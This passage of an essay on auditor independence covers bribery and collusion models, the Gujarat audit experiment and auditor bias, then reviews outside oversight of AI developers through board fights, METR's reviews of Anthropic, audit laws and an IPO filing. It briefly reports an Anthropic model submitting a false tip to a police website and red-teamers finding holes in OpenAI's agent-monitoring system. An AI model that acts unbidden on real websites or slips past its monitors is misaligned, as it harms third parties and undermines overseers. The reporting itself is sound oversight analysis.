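In practice, concealment probably gets harder as it grows, because every forger or helper might talk. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed more of the large US frauds than any other group. But the example still shows why a check that the leader cannot weaken may deter fraud better than a heavier fine. If an independent test had a 30% chance of exposing this fraud whatever the leader spent, cheating would not pay even at the original penalty of $40 million.

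### What an honest report costs the auditor

So far we have assumed that inspectors report everything they find. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) analyzes what an auditor stands to lose by doing so. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business. Later audits cost less, and a rival would have to bear the starting costs again, so an auditor usually earns more from an existing client than from a new one. The client can threaten to take that profit away by switching auditors. But an auditor caught covering up for one client may lose the others too.

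Let V be the auditor's expected future profit from this client, L the profit from all its other clients, and q the chance that a false report later comes out and ruins the auditor. An honest report costs the auditor this client and leaves L. A false report keeps both, V + L, but only with probability 1 − q. Honesty pays better if

q × (V + L) > V

If one client is worth $5 million to an auditor and the others $45 million, the auditor should report honestly on that client whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. If the other clients were worth only $5 million, the threshold would be 50%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent because they have more to lose.

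Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the world, does not fit this theory well. One explanation is that individual partners decide what to sign. A partner whose career depends on a single large client like Enron has the incentives of a very small firm. The partner also shares the damage from a scandal with thousands of uninvolved colleagues.

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the prospect of next year's contract is legal and has the same effect as a bribe.

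### When a side deal pays

A leader can also offer an inspector a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit the economist Jean Tirole with the first model of bribery in a three-party hierarchy, published in 1986. In the model, a supervisor watches an agent and reports to a "principal", such as the shareholders. To prevent bribery, the principal has to make honesty at least as profitable for the supervisor as the best side deal the agent can offer.

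In the example above, an auditor who accepts a bribe B ends up with B plus a 1 − q chance of keeping V + L. The lowest bribe worth taking is therefore

q × (V + L) − V

If the auditor reports honestly, the leader is certain to pay the penalty F, while a false report leaves a chance q of paying it later. The leader would therefore offer at most (1 − q) × F for a false report. If the auditor would accept less than that, a deal can make both better off.

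With a 30% chance of later exposure, the auditor would accept a bribe of $10 million and the leader would pay up to $28 million. If they settle on $10 million, the leader's expected cost when the auditor finds the fraud falls from the full $40 million penalty to $22 million, which is the bribe plus a 30% chance of the penalty. Even if the leader spends nothing on concealment and the auditor has the same 30% chance of finding the fraud, the expected cost of cheating falls from $12 million to $6.6 million. That is less than the $10 million gain, so the inspection no longer deters the leader.

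The table shows how some common remedies would change the two prices. In the rows with separate income, the auditor still earns $50 million in total, but none of it depends on this client.

| Remedy | Lowest bribe the auditor would take | Highest bribe the leader would pay | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $28 million | yes |
| Double the leader's penalty | $10 million | $56 million | yes |
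| Separate income | $15 million | $28 million | yes |
| 45% chance of later exposure | $17.5 million | $22 million | yes |
| Separate income and 45% chance of exposure | $22.5 million | $22 million | no |

Doubling the penalty makes cheating costlier, but it also gives the leader more reason to pay the inspector to stay silent. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a fuller model, where a harsher punishment for the manager made collusion more expensive to prevent. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when owners cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless to them, however severe the penalties for fraud.

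The owners could instead outbid the manager by rewarding honest reports. But the manager would offer almost the whole gain as a bribe to avoid losing it, so the reward would have to be about as large, and the auditor would collect everything the owners recovered. The owners would also have to pay honest auditors for refusing bribes they would have refused anyway. For that reason, tolerating some collusion can cost the owners less than preventing all of it. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) sets out this trade-off.

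A manager may also pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this form of collusion from paying for a false report. Paying a supervisor not to look is probably harder to prove, because a supervisor who never looked has no finding to hide.

### Sending a second auditor

In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarrée compared internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but might collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract sometimes used the internal auditor routinely and sent in the external one at random. The threat of an external audit then provides much of the deterrence without the cost of conducting one every time.

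Andersen's conduct at Enron makes it hard to assume that external auditors never collude. Kofman and Lawarrée drop that assumption in their prisoner's dilemma model and suppose that every supervisor can be bribed. Their solution is for owners to send two supervisors at once. If the reports disagree, the owners punish the supervisor who lied and reward the one who told the truth.

Suppose the manager has $10 million to protect, and so can offer each supervisor at most $5 million. The owners set both the punishment and the reward at $6 million. One supervisor's payoffs are then:

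| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | $6 million |
| Take the bribe and lie | −$1 million | $5 million |

Each supervisor makes $1 million more by telling the truth than by lying, whatever the other does. If both lied, each would be $5 million richer than if both told the truth, but neither can rely on the other to lie.

The scheme fails if the two supervisors can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. This is a serious weakness in auditing, where four firms check most of the world's large companies.

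Doing every inspection twice is also expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée studied sending the second supervisor only some of the time. They found that this could not stop collusion if the supervisors always knew who had gone first, or if they never knew. The owners had to tell the second supervisor some of the time that another had gone first, without letting the manager know whether they had done so. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already lied is sure of a reward for reporting it. The manager, who has already paid one bribe, cannot profitably offer a second one large enough to prevent the report.

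### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have an independent environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and wastewater pollution, and send a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed a false report.

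Few people trusted the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the reform, which had four parts:

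- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, meaning independent repeats of part of an inspection to test the inspector. They measured the same pollutants in the same places for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
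- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges secretly back-checked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

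Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers. According to the back-checks, 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good:

| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
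| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some readings still clustered under the limit, which suggests that false reporting did not end.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants than at the others. This is strong evidence that the arrangement affected what auditors reported, and that the reform had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

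The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when incentive pay began, so the pay probably helped. They argued that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. This fits the example above, in which neither separate income nor a higher chance of exposure was enough alone.

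About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

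The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly, and they made nearly all the reductions. More truthful audits would probably have changed little if the regulator had punished nobody.

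Duflo and colleagues put the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but said these figures depended on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Despite those limits, this is the best evidence that auditors report more honestly when the inspected company no longer chooses or pays them. Some proposals for auditing AI developers would make a similar change to who pays the auditor.

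### More inspections, chosen at random

The regulator also had its own inspectors, and some of the same researchers tested whether sending them more often would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 960 Gujarat plants into two groups of almost equal size. In one group, inspections roughly doubled, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials, reports in a summary with the same title that each plant in that group could expect an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

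The extra inspections, assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated that an inspection reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator picked the plant as when the plant was picked at random. That estimate comes from a simulation, not directly from the experiment, but it is consistent with the weak effect of the random visits.

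The two Gujarat studies are compatible because they randomized different things. Choosing the auditor at random prevents a plant from picking a lenient one, whereas choosing which plants to visit at random wastes visits on plants that give little cause for concern. Germany's accounting panel had a similar problem when it drew companies at random from its high-risk pool.

But discretion only helps if the regulator has good information and wants to use it. According to the same study, the Gujarat regulator had poor information on pollution, so better measurement would have reduced emissions further. A regulator that trusts or fears a company can also use its discretion to avoid inspecting it. Choosing a share of inspections at random would limit that risk, though some visits would be wasted.

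### Inspections on known days

A company that can predict inspections can comply on those days and break the rules on others. Suppose a monitor runs one day in six and a factory pollutes illegally on ten days. If the monitoring days are random, the chance of recording at least one violation is about 84%. If the factory knows the schedule, it can reduce that chance to zero.

Many US air monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule the federal government published in advance. Using satellite readings, the economist Eric Zou reported in 2021 that the air was significantly dirtier on days when these monitors were off. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that some local governments, which could face federal restrictions if their readings were too high, were helping to keep those readings low.

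Plants in Gujarat, even those with reformed audits, also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution filters that day. Only the back-checks were unannounced, like the EPA's extra emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal.

### Bias the auditor does not notice

The models assume that a dishonest auditor knows the truth and decides to hide it. That seems right for pollution readings, since an auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample must know it is invented. But accounting often requires judgment, such as estimating what an asset would sell for when nobody is buying, and an auditor may then favor the client without realizing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called this "moral seduction" and argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised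 them.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five difficult cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

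The difference is modest, but nobody's pay or career depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In another experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Each group was negotiating the sale of a fictional company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. The advisers reported to their clients and then gave the researchers a private valuation, earning a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure.

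The advisers could not set their roles aside even when they valued the company privately. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by only about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

Advisers who received a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing by favoring their client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and advisers whose pay depended on the sale price or on a client's promise of future work. A third experiment, again with flat fees, varied whether the adviser and client had met. Advisers who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased, but this could have been chance. Each of these experiments had only 56 advisers, split among six conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay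 or of meeting the client.

For accounting, this evidence suggests that a flat fee from a central fund would not be enough if auditors still thought of the company as their client. Someone other than the company would also have to choose the auditors and receive their report. A 2004 study of laboratory markets by the accounting researchers Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike supports this view. People playing auditors gave in to managers less often when investors had the power to hire and fire the auditors. Those investors made the choice themselves, though, whereas a listed company's shareholders usually just vote on the firm that its audit committee has picked.

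Unconscious bias also weakens the case for relying on penalties, because auditors who believe their own judgment see little risk in signing. Back-checks should still work if the second person does not know the first one's answer and has no tie to the client. They are easier to do for a chimney's emissions than for the value of a rarely traded asset, where two honest experts may disagree by millions.

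### Rich companies, forged evidence and political allies

In both the models and the field experiment, auditors report more honestly when the company cannot reward or dismiss them and someone independent repeats part of their work. In both, honest reports deter only leaders who expect a penalty. None of this research tested those remedies against a chief executive with billions of dollars, forged documents and friends in government.

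The plants in the Gujarat experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital. They may have been able to afford a side payment to an auditor, but they could not afford a campaign against a national regulator. A large company can hire the back-checkers' best staff or offer their employer other work. The model can include such spending as a higher bribe or a lower chance of exposure, but nobody has measured how far a very large company can raise the bribe or reduce the chance of exposure.

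Forged evidence is a separate problem because it can mislead even an honest auditor. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that every supervisor learns the truth without error and can prove it. The engineering colleges in Gujarat came close to meeting that assumption by collecting their own samples of smoke and water. At Wirecard, a randomly assigned and centrally paid auditor would have received the same letters from the same trustee as EY. A back-check would have helped only if the second auditor had gone to the bank instead of rereading the letters.

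The models also assume that the principal, who receives the auditor's reports, wants the truth and will act on it. If the principal sides with the company, better incentives for auditors do little good. The Gujarat regulator helped to design the experiment and already punished the worst polluters. But FAA managers overseeing Boeing overruled their own engineers, and BaFin filed a criminal complaint against journalists who were right about Wirecard.

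Political allies can also get the inspection requirement removed. While the Gujarat experiment was under way, companies there asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. They lost, but a company with enough influence to get such a requirement removed would not need to bribe an auditor.

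## How outside checks on AI developers have worked so far

Frontier AI developers have far more money than the plants in Gujarat, and they hold nearly all the evidence about their own systems. No court or official inquiry has found a fraud like Enron's or Wirecard's at any of them. For a few years, directors, outside assessors and lawmakers have tried to find out what developers were doing. Their record so far shows how much they could learn and how far they could act on it.

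### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. Few boards had more formal freedom to act. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI that benefits humanity, and investors such as Microsoft could not vote them out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not hold a controlling block of votes as Elizabeth Holmes did at Theranos.

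On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. One of them was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

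Two of the new directors oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Without the full findings, outsiders cannot check which of Altman's statements the lawyers examined. Readers of the Powers report on Enron could make that kind of check.

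Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by pointing to the review's conclusion that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*, co-founder Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins. Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the memo as a self-deleting email because he feared Altman would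 otherwise find a way to suppress the accusations.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the incidents with the other people involved. He testified that he had since learned to treat secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

The testimony supports the directors' claim that they had specific complaints about Altman's honesty, but it does not establish that the complaints were true, which is still disputed. The board could have hired its own investigators before acting, as Wirecard's supervisory board did, and might then have had findings to show the staff. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it was little use against employees who could all move to Microsoft.

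### Who can dismiss the leaders in 2026

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the company's shares and has special rights over the company's board. Anthropic gives similar rights to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company.

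| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the company's board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over directors | Appoints all of them and can remove them at any time | Can select and remove a majority |
| Separation from the board | When OpenAI reorganized, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board | Trustees are separate from the directors |
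| Power over a particular model | A Foundation committee can stop a release | None directly |
| Main weakness | The overseers are mostly the people they oversee | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent |

The OpenAI Foundation's powers are broader, but using them against the company's board would mean overruling largely the same people, since the two boards share most of their members. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee that can stop a release. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to disagree with the company's directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that shareholders could rewrite the Trust, and the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

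Neither arrangement has faced a test like the one in November 2023, and neither removes the staff's power to leave. The boards of three other large developers are in a position closer to that of Theranos's board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders together hold most of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Directors at these companies can object or resign, but they cannot remove a founder who is determined to stay.

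### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Boards mostly see what managers show them, so oversight depends heavily on whether anyone else can examine the company from the inside. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been doing this at Anthropic since 2025. After its first review there, METR said its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. But METR found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

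Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of it for METR, based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

An assessment METR published in November went much deeper. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

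Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Their main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

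METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

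Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, but METR criticized it for leaving out the uncertainty. The wording still affected a safety decision. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' findings, thought Anthropic had crossed it by the autumn. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work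 had some influence, but the company had been examining the same data.

### A reviewer who needs permission

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and its reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could list the subjects it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check only the benchmark analysis.

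Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. But that doesn't explain withholding the evidence from officials who could keep it confidential. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. A Commons committee can demand papers but has little power to make a company based abroad hand them over. The US Congress could issue a subpoena, which Mowshowitz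 has urged it to consider.

Anthropic could also limit what METR studied by declining individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a particular result, but a reviewer with legal powers could have continued the check.

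METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. The West Virginia researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesels didn't need the company's permission, because anyone could get the cars. Outsiders can likewise test a public AI model, but they cannot get hold of one that is only in internal deployment, which means the developer uses it inside the company.

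METR has protected itself against some of the pressures on a paid auditor. It takes no fees from Anthropic, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. When a team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Even without fees, its need for access puts it under pressure much like that on an auditor who wants a contract renewed.

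The November review was nonetheless a real check. METR contradicted the company's emphasis, even though the company could have turned it away, and told readers how much was missing. But the review's terms suit a developer willing to be examined. A developer set on deceiving METR could have edited the records, coached the staff or refused the review, and METR could not have compelled a true answer. A review on these terms could not earn the top grade on a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels, which is for audits that rule out material deception by the company.

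Other reviews also depend on the developer's consent. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

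Since then Anthropic has widened METR's access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

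Anthropic has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. The partnership is small for a firm of Accenture's size, so Accenture as a whole hardly depends on it. But at Arthur Andersen, the pressure fell on the partners whose careers depended on Enron, so it would matter whether Accenture's evaluators report to anyone who sells Claude.

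### What developers disclose, and when

Anthropic has volunteered some embarrassing information. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report disclosed that one of its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap the company did not notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot it did not have to, but that readers must assume it had not silently left out the worst.

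Outside checks can also be limited by how long a developer takes to detect and report an incident. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On October 9, it made the case public, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites.

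No evidence suggests that Anthropic hid the tip during those two months. Unlike Enron's and Wirecard's managers, who knew what they were hiding, Anthropic seems not to have known about the tip, and the usual remedies for dishonest managers would not have changed that. An outside auditor who relied on Anthropic's own list of incidents in August would have found nothing wrong with it. The harm was slight, but the same delay could matter a great deal if a model did something worse.

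Employees are another important source of information, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and could cancel the shares of those who refused. After the news site Vox exposed the practice, Altman said he was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI prepared its public statements about safety, so his view deserves weight. But a complaint about culture does not show that any particular report was false. To determine that, someone would need to see the drafts and the test results behind them.

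### Who must have an audit

Legislators have begun to require outside checks, but only a few rules oblige a developer to accept one.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. The act also sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually, so the auditor can test their conduct against it. Developers must arrange their own audits, so they will presumably choose and pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits.

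California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and state in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an audit. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and a false police tip that ended up as spam would probably not qualify. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and bans materially false statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

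Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on September 9, 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence, and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to have their systems audited.

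The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that includes by default any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

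OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary EU code of practice that also calls for providers to hire outside evaluators. Meta has refused to sign it. Signatories can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

| Rule | Who must accept an outside check | Who does it | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | An independent third party | Presumably the developer | Under rules set by the act |
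| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, if a developer wants an audit | Whoever hires them | By agreement |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed, with exceptions | Outside evaluators | The provider | Enough to carry out the evaluation |

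Only the AI Act gives people who don't work for the developer a legal right to see its model. The Commission must still decide to use that right, as BaFin had to with Wirecard, and it has few AI staff compared with the developers. In the United States, Congress has not passed the proposed FRONTIER Act, so federal law does not require AI developers to have safety audits.

### The White House accord

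The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord set no dates for doing so.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed to a set of deadlines. By December 31, each is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

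Under these deadlines, the companies may hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit them against. If a company writes its standards after choosing its auditor, the two could agree on tests that the company will pass. The auditor could also help to improve weak standards, but it would then be judging its own advice, as Andersen did with the Raptors.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could therefore keep the same promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. After Enron, Congress limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord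 does neither, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

### What going public adds

Anthropic's plan to list its shares subjects it to a much older set of checks. To sell shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement with audited accounts and a description of its main risks. SEC staff can send the filing back with questions, and the company cannot complete the sale until the SEC allows the statement to take effect.

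The largest change is in who is liable for a false statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defense. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. That gives directors and bankers a personal reason to question claims they might otherwise accept. Theranos never filed a registration statement, so its directors never faced this liability.

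Anthropic put its announcement about the research threshold in an amended version of this filing. A statement there carries more legal risk than the same words in a voluntary risk report. US law usually protects companies from lawsuits over honest forecasts, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings. Investors' lawyers will have reason to compare the filing with what METR saw, and in a lawsuit they could demand the redacted evidence.

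Once listed, a company must also follow the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on audit committees, certified accounts and whistleblowers, as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already do.

But securities law protects investors, and its checks cover little beyond their financial interests. A financial audit does not test whether a model is safe or measure how quickly AI is speeding up research. No rule requires a developer to report how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, the question METR had to abandon. A company can also accurately disclose a grave danger from a model, sell its shares and keep building the model, because the SEC has no authority to stop it.

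## Oversight designs for AI developers tested against the five cases

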